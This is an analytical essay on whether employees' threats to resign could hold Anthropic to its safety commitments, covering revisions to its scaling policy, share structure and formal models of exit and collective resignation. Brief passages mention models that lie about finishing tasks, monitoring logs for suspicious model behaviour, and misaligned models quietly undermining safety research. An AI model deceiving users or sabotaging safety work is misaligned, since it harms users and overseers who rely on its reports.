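# Can the threat of staff resignations hold Anthropic to its safety commitments?

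## What Anthropic has promised and who can hold it to that

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that develops the Claude models, which write text and computer code and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned for years that such systems could do great harm. Since 2023 the company has published rules for itself on the safeguards it will put in place as its models grow more capable, but the rules are voluntary and Anthropic can rewrite them. In November 2026 it became a listed company, with outside shareholders who want it to grow. Its employees may be better placed than any outsider to make it keep its word, since the company depends on their work and they can withdraw it. How much that threat could achieve depends first on what Anthropic has promised and who else could enforce it.

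### The policy of September 2023

Anthropic issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each pairing a degree of dangerous capability, such as serious help towards mass-casualty weapons, with the safeguards Anthropic would need before going further. If its models' capabilities got ahead of its safeguards, the company had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. This commitment did not depend on what rival companies did. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, also describes the old policy as a set of capability levels with required mitigations and a commitment to pause.

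Anthropic loosened parts of the policy well before it gave up that promise. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) lists the changes. In October 2024 the company kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but it lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. It also stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it had built models at the level below. Two months later it removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that its ASL-3 security standard had to withstand.

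The policy still had some effect in those years. In his critical reading, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz, who follows the industry closely, credits the policy with getting the ASL-3 safeguards built and prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks. He adds that Anthropic changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

### What the February 2026 revision removed

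On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which dropped the unilateral commitment to stop. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", as Futurism reported. In the new policy, Anthropic argues that catastrophic risk depends on all the leading developers together, so if one careful company pauses while the others carry on, the least careful set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

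That is a serious argument, and anyone who thinks a lone pause is useless will see little loss in the change. But it does change the kind of promise Anthropic has made. An observer who previously had to ask only whether the safeguards were ready must now also ask what competitors are doing and how Anthropic interprets the evidence about them. Employees who had joined under the old promise had to decide whether the new one was good enough.

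The current text contains promises of very different strength:

| Status in version 3.4 | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Firm commitments | A public Risk Report every three to six months; unredacted copies for at least 200 employees; outside review in defined cases; a channel for staff to report breaches, with protection from retaliation; safeguards against chemical and biological misuse no weaker than ASL-3 |
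| Public goals | The Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated targets for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, on which Anthropic grades itself in public |
| Conditional delay | Two scenarios, both of which turn on the position of competitors |
| Recommendations only | The standards that Anthropic thinks the whole industry should meet, which it will not commit to meeting alone |

The firm commitments are mostly about procedure, namely what Anthropic will write down and who gets to read it. The goals are more about substance, and some have produced results. In February 2026 the company set a goal of building an in-house method for finding ways around its safeguards that would match or beat the outside researchers in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. But Anthropic may revise its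 goals, and if it misses one, it only has to report the miss.

Both delay scenarios concern a model the policy calls "highly capable", meaning one that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research. The first applies if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Until it can, it must delay development and release, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. Anthropic must then match their precautions, and delay until it does.

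That leaves out the case Kaplan's argument is about, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. In such a race, Anthropic commits only to "strongly consider" a pause. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Amodei goes a little further in his own name. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable" but writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe AI was impossible. He gives no test for reaching that belief.

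Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic has basically given up hard commitments on releasing models and now relies on arguments it finds reasonable. That is close to right about the decision to train or release a model, but it gives too little weight to the procedural promises, because other people can see when a report is missing or a complainant is punished.

### The threshold that Anthropic met in November 2026

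On 10 November 2026, days before its shares began trading, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the revised policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research.

Anthropic can meet that threshold in either of two ways. The first is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is for the pace of AI progress to double, so that two years of ordinary progress happen in one. Anthropic must "observe or expect" this doubling, and the automation of research must plausibly be a large part of the cause. In Anthropic's worked example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the pace, it would grow 9 × 9 = 81 times in a year. The worry is that faster research produces better models, which speed up research again, until every other danger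 in the policy arrives too quickly for anyone to prepare.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic's statement about the threshold changed across three versions of its share prospectus. On 26 October, Anthropic wrote that it had not designated any of its current models as past the threshold. In the amended version of 2 November, it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. By the version of 10 November, it had determined that it met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. On 9 November, in the technical documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other a trend.

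Outside evidence suggests that the call was already close in the summer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to an unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, the private figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, against a threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards the view that the models had "not yet" crossed it.

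Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. It calls for a programme of work:

- ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers;
- complete logs of critical AI development, with AI searching them for suspicious behavior by people or models;
- systematic tests of what its models are inclined to do, using methods that look inside them;
- internal testing of safeguards that outperforms the bug bounty;
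- published reports on all of this, subject to outside review.

By contrast, the older 2025 versions of the policy required safeguards at a similar threshold, for AI that dramatically accelerates the growth of AI. Anthropic also made a general commitment not to train or deploy models without the required safeguards.

It is unclear whether the November statement triggers the delay scenarios, because they apply to a model that crosses the threshold and Anthropic's determination was about a trend. Even if Anthropic has such a model or soon will, the first scenario also requires a clear lead over everyone else. Amodei has written that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as quoted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The second scenario requires evidence that all the relevant rivals are safe, and Anthropic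 itself judges both its lead and their safety.

Even so, Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had put off the first main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. He wrote that no incident had forced the decision. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it to help build better ones. The Straits Times, in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026), pointed out that Amodei had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. Six weeks matters in a close race, so the training delay counts against the view that Anthropic will never slow down alone. But management chose the delay and its length, and can end it.

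### Who decides

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report and make the final decision on development and release. The board of directors learns of the decision afterwards, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic needs explicit approval from both only when its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers pose similar risks anyway.

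The same two officers propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect. It issued five versions between February and July 2026. Leaders who found a commitment too burdensome could therefore amend it publicly without technically breaking it, as happened with the commitment to pause.

On paper the trust is the strongest check. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, the trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, with the power to elect and remove a majority of the directors. A board majority can ordinarily dismiss a chief executive. But the trust had not been quick to use its power. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, found that one of the trust's four board seats had been empty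 since a director resigned in May. That left three directors the trust had chosen and three it had not, and Amodei could break a tie. The agreement that governs the trust was still secret then.

The founders hold the other large block of power. The seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of every director the trust does not choose. The share has no economic value, and issuing new stock cannot dilute it. It lapses only when fewer than three founders have remained in the arrangement for 90 days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, and that they can overrule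 the trust together with the employees, who receive stock with votes on a few matters.

### Why shareholders cannot enforce the policy

Members of the public can buy only Class A shares, which carry one vote each and together never have more than 49.9% of the total votes. Anthropic warns these buyers that they generally cannot affect any outcome "regardless of how they vote". A small exception is that if most of the founders cannot agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes follow the split among the Class A holders. Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google mainly hold non-voting shares.

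Anthropic's legal form gives investors few additional grounds for enforcing its commitments. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance stockholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty leaves directors wide discretion and does not turn a voluntary policy into a contract. Investors also may not want to enforce the pause, even if they could. The shares had slipped below their US$83 offer price in the week before Amodei announced his delay, and The Straits Times described investor pressure as a force for releasing models sooner.

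Outside reviewers have no power to overrule Anthropic, though they can embarrass it. Anthropic selects them with the trust's approval. The firm that checks Anthropic's compliance about once a year examines procedure, not results.

That leaves the roughly 5,300 people who work there, some of whom know far more than any investor. At least 200 of them, possibly under 4% of the workforce, receive the Risk Reports in full. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy included a promise to give the full text to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic also has to keep recruiting. Amodei writes that many employees joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down that this was why, so that competitors will behave better. But people who joined because of a practice may also leave if Anthropic drops it.

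### Resignation as leverage

A safety-motivated exit is a resignation by someone who thinks their employer is handling the dangers of AI badly. Staff have leverage when they can change a leader's decision by making the alternative less attractive. A resignation gives them leverage only if leaders see it coming and can prevent it by deciding differently, as with the threat "We will leave if you release this model without the safeguards." A researcher who quits without giving a reason, or only after the release, may be acting on conscience but puts little pressure on that decision.

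A whistleblower tells the board, a regulator or the press about something the company has hidden or done wrong, and may well keep their job. Whistleblowing is most effective when the company has broken a rule. If Anthropic skipped a Risk Report, an employee could report it through the internal channel, which includes at least one executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. An employee who believes Anthropic should pause while its rivals race ahead has no breach to report, because since February 2026 the policy has not required a pause in that situation, but they can still argue for one or resign. Employees can also resign and blow the whistle, and Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

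In ordinary turnover, people leave for better pay, poor health or a new project, and a company of this size plans for it. Anthropic may lose just as much skill when they go, but no change in its safety policy would have kept them. Outsiders often cannot tell these departures from protest resignations, since people who leave need not explain themselves and many have more than one reason. A count of departures is therefore weak evidence of protest unless the people who left have said why.

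## When a threat to resign changes a leader's decision

Anthropic's leaders can rewrite most of the company's promises, and few outsiders could stop them. Staff who want a promise kept therefore have to make breaking it cost more than keeping it. Leaders who weigh only those two costs will give way if

**q × D > C**

where q is the chance that the threatened resignations happen, D is the damage they would do to the company, and C is the cost of keeping the promise. All three are the leaders' own estimates. Employees who fully intend to leave have no leverage over an executive who thinks they are bluffing.

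Some people who threaten to resign may be leaving anyway, and leaders gain nothing by giving in to them. If a group has a 30% chance of leaving after a broken promise and a 10% chance after a kept one, keeping the promise lowers the risk by only 20 percentage points, so q is 0.2.

### A worked example

Suppose Anthropic has promised to hold back a model until certain safeguards work, and the safeguards need another six weeks. The delay would cost $1 billion in lost sales and a weaker position against competitors. Forty researchers threaten to resign if the company releases the model early, and losing them would cost $3 billion in stalled projects, hiring and bad publicity. If q is 0.2, the expected loss from breaking the promise is 0.2 × 3 = $0.6 billion. That is less than $1 billion, so the leaders release the model. These figures are invented to make it easy to see what happens when each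 term changes.

| Case | q | D ($bn) | C ($bn) | q × D ($bn) | Leaders' choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 3 | 1 | 0.6 | Break the promise |
| Threat twice as believable | 0.4 | 3 | 1 | 1.2 | Keep it |
| Departures twice as damaging | 0.2 | 6 | 1 | 1.2 | Keep it |
| Delay half as costly | 0.2 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Keep it |
| Year-long pause, departures certain | 1.0 | 3 | 20 | 3 | Break the promise |
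| Publishing a report on time, departures unlikely | 0.01 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.03 | Keep it |

Doubling q (the probability that staff resign), doubling D (the damage if they do) or halving C (the cost of keeping the promise) would each tip the decision, and the three changes are equivalent in the formula. In practice, some terms can change more than others. Because q cannot exceed 1, the threat fails whenever D is smaller than C, however determined the staff are. D is also roughly capped, because a company can hire and reorganise. C varies far more, from almost nothing for publishing a report on time to many billions for a long pause in a close race. The decision will therefore often depend on which promise is at stake, regardless of how willing staff are to resign.

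The threat of resignations works best on promises that are easy to keep, such as the procedural ones that make up most of Anthropic's firm commitments. It works least well on the promise to pause, which is much harder to keep and which many safety-minded people care about most.

C also depends on what leaders believe. An executive who values the safeguards for their own sake will see the delay as partly a benefit, which lowers C. Sometimes C falls below zero, and staff then don't need to make a threat. An executive who accepts Anthropic's argument that pausing alone lets careless rivals take the lead will add that harm to C, and may sincerely think that breaking the promise is safer. Staff might do better to argue with this executive than to threaten them, since a good argument lowers C directly. Leaders may also worry that giving in once will encourage more threats, and that worry raises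 C.

The example treats the threat as all or nothing, but leaders usually face several possible outcomes. They might see a 70% chance that nobody leaves, a 25% chance that ten people leave, costing $0.4 billion, and a 5% chance that 300 leave, costing $12 billion. The expected loss is (0.25 × 0.4) + (0.05 × 12) = $0.7 billion, of which $0.6 billion comes from the unlikely mass departure. The expected loss therefore depends largely on whether a few resignations could set off many.

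### Why an employee would go through with it

An employee leaves if the moral and practical reasons to go outweigh the pay and influence they would lose. Those reasons might include an objection to the work, a more useful job elsewhere, or the departure of colleagues they admire. The lost pay includes any shares that have not yet vested, which the employee forfeits by leaving.

Staff threaten to resign before leaders decide whether to break a commitment, but they have to carry out the threat afterwards, when leaving can no longer change the decision. Someone who wanted only to change that decision then has no reason to resign, and leaders who realise this can ignore the threat. The threat is more credible from someone who would still have a reason to leave afterwards, because they would find it wrong to keep working there, have another job waiting, or want leaders to believe their next threat.

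One Anthropic employee has described keeping a written list, begun before joining, of things that would make them quit. It includes a severe or wilful violation of the Responsible Scaling Policy and the abolition of the Long-Term Benefit Trust without a good replacement. The employee also resolved not to count pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay. Such a list makes it harder to talk oneself into staying, but it raises q only if leaders know what is on it, and the employee preferred not to publish it in full.

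### Exit and voice

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, gives the standard account of how people respond when they dislike an organisation's products or policies. Customers, members and employees can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or try to influence the organisation, which he called voice.

Managers listen more carefully to a complaint from someone who could leave, so the possibility of exit can strengthen voice. But actual departures can weaken it, because the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, and they would also have complained the loudest. One of the book's examples is the Nigerian railway, which continued to serve its customers badly even though lorries competed with it for freight. The customers most likely to complain had switched to lorries, and because the state covered the railway's losses, its managers had little reason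 to worry about losing them.

The same could happen at an AI company if its most safety-minded researchers left and it could replace their technical work. The company would lose some skill, but its leaders would no longer face their most persistent critics. Leaders who find the criticism tiresome might count that as a gain, which would make D smaller than it looks from outside. The next threat would also be weaker, because the people most willing to carry it out would already have left.

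Hirschman argues that loyal members put off leaving and first try to change things from inside, which gives their threat to leave more weight when they finally make it. Departures can also lead others to speak out. After the researcher Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two current employees publicly confirmed some of his claims, Fortune (2026) reported.

Gehlbach's later paper, *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, comes close to the inequality above. It treats exit as a costly decision that leaders may be able to prevent by choosing a different policy. Voice, the capacity to take part in setting policy, is also costly, but it gives members a share of what everyone saves by avoiding exit. In the worked example, if the forty researchers were certain to leave, keeping the promise would cost the company $1 billion and prevent a $3 billion loss, for a net saving of $2 billion. Leaders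 who faced only the threat of exit could do the minimum needed to stop people leaving and keep the rest of the saving. Staff who also had a real say in policy could claim some of it, perhaps as a longer test period or better access to the evidence.

It may be a mistake to treat voice purely as a burden, as Hirschman himself came to think. The protests that followed the American invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings in 1970 reminded him that people sometimes seek out voice and find it deeply fulfilling. Employees who feel that way will speak up more often than a calculation of their interests would predict. They may also stay longer at a company they disagree with because arguing with it has become a worthwhile part of the job, and leaders who notice this will lower their estimate of q.

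### How a few resignations can become many, or stop at one

Few people want to resign alone. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter described this kind of reluctance as a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before a person will. At that point, the benefits of joining in begin to exceed the costs for that person. Granovetter applied the idea to strikes, among other cases. Being one of only a few strikers is dangerous, so he expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it.

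His main example is a crowd of 100 people in a square who might riot. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That brings in the person with threshold 1, the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first rioter breaks a window and nobody joins in. A newspaper would describe the original crowd as a mob of radicals and this one as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker, even though the two crowds are almost identical. Granovetter concludes that it is risky to infer what a group's members wanted from what the group did.

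In mathematical form, let r(t) be the proportion who have joined at time t, and F(x) the proportion whose thresholds are no higher than x. Then

**r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]**

If 60% have joined so far, the next count will include everyone whose threshold is 60% or less. The process stops when the proportion who have joined, r, equals the proportion whose threshold is r or less, F(r).

The outcome can also be fragile when thresholds are less evenly spaced. Granovetter also worked through a crowd of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the thresholds lie close together, only a handful of people join. As they spread out, the number rises gradually to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 once the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2, even though the average person is no more willing to riot than before.

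Friendships change the result again. Suppose someone with a threshold of 50% counts each friend twice. If 48 of the 100 people in a crowd have joined a riot, including 15 of this person's 20 friends, the person counts 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. But friendship can also hold a crowd back. When Granovetter's group simulated friendships in the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, the most common outcome for most of the settings they tried was a single rioter.

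This makes q hard for Anthropic's leaders to estimate. Even if an internal survey showed that most researchers strongly objected to a decision, only one of them might resign. A survey could also show modest discontent shortly before a mass departure, if the thresholds happened to be spaced so that each resignation triggered the next. This uncertainty deters leaders somewhat, because even a small chance of a very large exit can account for most of the expected loss. But staff cannot easily use it deliberately, because they do not know one another's thresholds either.

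The model also connects with Hirschman's worry about who leaves first. If the one person willing to resign alone does so and nobody follows, that person will be gone by the next dispute. Nobody will then resign first unless the remaining staff still count the earlier departure when deciding whether to leave.

Granovetter's model may exaggerate the fragility, because the people in it follow their thresholds exactly and real people are less consistent. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour can make the outcome less sensitive to small changes in the group, and so more predictable. In the broken crowd, for example, if someone with a threshold of 2 occasionally joins when only one other person has, the gap closes and the process continues.

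Resignations also differ from riots in ways that can weaken the threat. Rioters can see who has joined them, but colleagues may not know which departures were protests. People leave jobs over months rather than hours, which gives the company time to fill posts and calm those who remain. A growing exodus makes leaving feel safer and more likely to work, but it can also make some careful people less willing to leave, because they think the company now needs them more.

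Staff can partly avoid this problem by announcing their intentions together before anyone leaves, as most of OpenAI's workforce did within a few days in November 2023. They can also sign pledges that bind only if enough colleagues sign.

### Breaches that come in small steps

So far we have assumed that leaders either keep or break the promise on a particular day. Companies more often loosen their commitments gradually, which makes a threat to resign less likely to change the leaders' decision.

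A threat of resignations that would stop leaders from breaking a promise outright can fail to stop them from weakening it gradually. In the earlier example, keeping the promise costs $1 billion. If breaking it outright would bring q to 0.4, the expected loss is 0.4 × $3 billion = $1.2 billion, so the leaders keep it. But suppose they can weaken it in five steps, each saving $0.2 billion and carrying a 5% chance of the departures. The expected loss at each step is 0.05 × $3 billion = $0.15 billion, so every step looks worthwhile. After all five, the promise is gone, and the total expected loss was at most $0.75 billion.

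Safety commitments can weaken this way without anyone planning it. Anthropic gave reasons for lengthening the interval between its evaluations, for narrowing the threats its security had to withstand and for dropping its unilateral promise to pause, and an employee could accept each reason in good faith. Each new version of the policy looks like a modest edit of the previous one, even though the central promise of the September 2023 version has gone. Recruits usually judge changes against the policy in force when they joined, because that is the one they know. In a fast-growing company, the people who remember the original terms soon become a minority.

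Writing down in advance what would make them resign helps employees, because the list stays the same while the policy changes, but the entries must be specific. People can check whether a condition like "I will leave if Anthropic releases a model that has failed its own security test" has been met, while "I will leave if I lose trust in the leadership" depends on a judgement that may also change over time.

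Staff may also disagree about whether a breach has happened. Leaders can point out that Anthropic's policy always allowed for revision. Critics of the February 2026 revision argued that the company and its supporters had presented the pause as a real commitment for years, and that changing it once it became inconvenient amounted to breaking it. The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite conceded that people could easily have thought the company was binding its future decisions, and wrote that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. The employee with the list of reasons to quit judged that the revision met none of them. Both sides could quote the policy accurately and still disagree about what kind of promise it had been.

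This sort of disagreement reduces the threat more than a simple count suggests. Suppose sixty people would resign over a clear breach, but only a third of them think one has occurred. At most twenty will leave. If the other forty include the people who would have gone second and third, only one person might leave. Agreement is harder still because most employees do not see the full Risk Reports and may have to rely on colleagues who cannot share everything they have read.

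### The argument for staying

Many people who worry about AI work at Anthropic because they think the company is safer with them inside it. As an argument against resigning, their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. If I leave, the company will fill my post.
2. The person who takes it will care less about safety than I do.
3. Whoever holds the post affects how safely the company behaves.
4. Nothing I could do elsewhere would make up for the difference.
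5. So I should stay, even after a decision that I think is wrong.

This argument is valid, and its premises probably hold for some people. An engineer who runs an important safeguard may protect more people by keeping it working than by resigning over a policy dispute. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours accepts that such a job may be the best option for some readers. It also warns that some of these roles might be extremely harmful, and advises people who take one to be willing to leave if they conclude that the work does harm.

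If the company can quickly replace an employee who resigns, the resignation does it little harm and D is small, which is a reason to stay. If it can't, the employee has leverage, but the safety work may stop when they leave. Employees whose departure would hurt the company most therefore often feel least able to leave.

Whether the successor would be less careful depends on who applies. A public protest resignation might deter careful candidates, so that a less careful person gets the job. But it might also prompt leaders to appoint someone with a strong reputation for safety, to reassure the remaining staff.

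The premise about influence is the easiest to get wrong. Critics of safety work inside AI companies argue that people overestimate how much they influence those around them and underestimate how much they are influenced in return. An employee can partly check this by asking which decisions would have gone differently without them. Someone who can't name one after several years has less reason to rely on the premise, although technical safety research can be valuable even if it never changes an executive's mind.

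The claim that no work elsewhere would be as useful also needs checking case by case. Governments and independent evaluators need people who understand frontier models, and a former employee can often speak more freely than a current one.

A person who will never leave can't credibly threaten to resign. Their q is zero, so leaders can hear them out politely and carry on. Worse, the argument for staying gets stronger as the company's conduct gets worse, because a reckless company seems to need careful people more than a responsible one does. Someone who follows this argument consistently could stay through anything. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* describes this pattern among American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but remained in government. Their colleagues came to treat them as resident dissenters, whose objections everyone expected and could therefore discount.

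Employees who stay can still persuade colleagues, report violations and do useful research, so this reply does not show that anyone should resign today. But if they rule out resigning, they can no longer deter leaders by threatening to leave. Whether that matters depends on how much the threat deterred leaders in the first place.

A last example with invented numbers illustrates the disagreement. Suppose a serious breach would do 10 units of harm, and a careful employee who stays afterwards can undo 2 of them. If everyone knows the employee will always stay, the chance of a breach is 80%, and the expected harm is 0.8 × (10 − 2) = 6.4. If leaders know the employee would leave after a breach, the chance might fall to 50%. The expected harm would then be lower, at 0.5 × 10 = 5, even though nobody undoes the 2 units when the threat fails and the employee leaves.

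With these figures, the threat works only if it lowers the chance of a breach by more than 16 percentage points, to below 64%, since at 64% the expected harm is again 6.4. If it lowered the chance only to 75%, the expected harm would be 7.5, and a promise always to stay would have been better. A single researcher's threat will rarely have that much effect, but forty researchers acting together might, if the company would struggle to replace them.

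## How much departures would hurt Anthropic

D, the damage from departures, depends far more on who leaves than on how many do. Forty people are less than 1% of Anthropic's staff, but losing forty who train its models might delay the next one by months. The company could probably lose forty people from sales and finance without delaying a model.

This damage is easier to judge in weeks than in dollars. A promise to hold back a model costs Anthropic time, and so does losing the people who were building it. If only time mattered, leaders would keep the promise when

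**q × weeks lost through departures > weeks lost by keeping the promise**

If q is 0.2, as in the worked example, departures would have to set the company back by more than 30 weeks to protect a six-week delay. If q is 0.5, a setback of more than 12 weeks would be enough. Bad publicity and lost recruits would add to the harm.

### The people who know how to train a model

Few people have trained and improved the most capable models, and losing them would directly slow Anthropic's capability work. Nolan (2026) writes in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that their work can determine how quickly a company's models improve and how well it attracts future recruits. Much of the knowledge they use to work out why a training run went wrong, such as which experiments failed last year, exists only in their heads.

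Rivals' offers give a rough idea of what such people are worth. In the summer of 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often made offers in person to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple, according to OODA Loop. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in June that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman was not a neutral source, and probably few people received offers that large. Amodei refused to match Meta's pay because he thought doing so would be unfair to equally talented colleagues. In 2026, investors put $1.1 billion into a start-up at a valuation of $5.1 billion. Its founder, David Silver, had led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo.

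At $100 million each, forty such people would cost $4 billion, not far from the invented $3 billion in the worked example. But a rival pays for what a recruit will add to its own models, while Anthropic loses only the difference between that person and their replacement, plus the time the handover takes. Anthropic can easily afford to pay for replacements. Mowshowitz puts its cash before the listing at $131 billion, and *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) reports that the listing raised another $81 billion. Four billion dollars is about 2% of the total.

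Anthropic has also been able to hire senior people. *Anthropic's 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists co-founders of OpenAI and xAI among the year's recruits. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, came from DeepMind in the summer of 2026, and two AlphaFold colleagues soon followed. Even recruits like these have to learn how Anthropic's own systems work. A reasonable guess is that this takes most of them a few months. It would take longer if a whole team left together, since nobody would remain to teach the newcomers.

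DeepMind's losses are the nearest thing to a test of how much departures hurt a lab. The AlphaFold2 paper named 29 authors, 13 of whom have since left, according to Zeki Data, the British firm whose figures Nolan reports. Zeki also found that specialists in language models and multimodal systems made up 19.2% of the past year's leavers but only 15.6% of the joiners, and called this a net loss. However, DeepMind was recently hiring about two people for each one who left. If that ratio held all year, about 31 such specialists joined for every 19 who left. DeepMind may still have lost experience in the field, and headcounts don't measure how much that slowed its work.

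Anthropic's prospectus is of limited help in estimating how much departures would hurt the company. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company lists Amodei's reputation among its business risks. But risk factors fill about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages, and companies write them partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Warnings that a company depends on particular people are standard, and investors can't use them to estimate how many weeks the company would lose without those people.

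The founders are a special case because their departure could change who runs Anthropic. If five of the seven left the arrangement that holds their joint voting share, the share would lapse, and Mowshowitz expects that the Long-Term Benefit Trust would then run the company. A founder who sided with the staff would therefore worry the others more than any researcher could. But most of the founders are the people staff would be trying to influence.

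This group's leverage in a dispute about safety is further limited by how many of the people Anthropic badly needs would leave over a broken promise, and outsiders do not know that number.

### The safety teams

Anthropic's safety staff test models for dangerous capabilities and look for signs that a model is deceiving its users. They also build safeguards against using models to make weapons and supply the evidence for the Risk Reports. If they left, that work would slow immediately. Whether the next model would also be late would depend on how firmly leaders insisted on finishing the safety work first.

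The safety teams' threat to resign is weakest against the leaders who most need restraining. If those teams left, leaders who intended to keep Anthropic's firm commitments would have to delay training, because they need people to prepare the Risk Reports, keep the chemical and biological safeguards working and, since November, carry out the programme that the research-automation threshold calls for. Less scrupulous leaders could publish a thinner report, revise the public goals and start training on schedule.

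Whether the threat works could depend on whether the company would release a model without its safety researchers' work. As an invented example, suppose keeping a safety promise would delay a release by six weeks, and leaders see a 50% chance that half the safety researchers would resign if the company broke it. If the company would not release the model without their work, it might lose 14 weeks rebuilding the teams. The expected loss would be seven weeks, which is longer than the delay, so the threat could hold leaders to the promise. If the company would release the model anyway, it might lose two weeks to confusion and bad press. The expected loss would then be one week, too little to outweigh the six-week delay.

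Amodei's public position puts him closer to the first kind of leader. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies must slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. On that view, the company's pace depends partly on its safety teams, and losing them would cause further delay. His decision in November to postpone a training stage fits this view. But Anthropic's policy does not require its leaders to keep it, and a different chief executive, or Amodei under more pressure from competitors, could consider the loss of safety staff much less harmful.

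Some safety work also has commercial value. Customers do not want a model that ignores instructions or lies about whether it has finished a task, so even a company that cared only about revenue would quickly replace departing staff who work to prevent this. It would have less reason to replace someone who studies dangers that no customer has yet encountered.

Finding equally careful replacements for careful staff could be slow. Amodei writes that responsible practices attract talent, and calls the pressure this puts on competitors "very strong". He has an interest in believing this, but if he is right, a public walkout by the safety teams would put off the candidates best suited to replace them. Anthropic could instead appoint people who cared less about the broken promise, or give more of the work to Claude. Nolan reports that the company already warns investors that its models increasingly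 perform its research, "including our safety research", and that misaligned models could undermine that work. If Claude took over from departed safety researchers, the work would continue, but fewer people would be left to notice if Claude was doing it badly.

### The rest of the staff

The remaining employees sell Claude, support customers, write product code and run the business. SignalFire (2026), a venture capital firm that tracks hiring, found that human resources and recruiting make up 9.2% of staff across six leading AI companies, finance 5.1% and legal 2.3%. In a company of 5,300, those shares would be about 490, 270 and 120 people.

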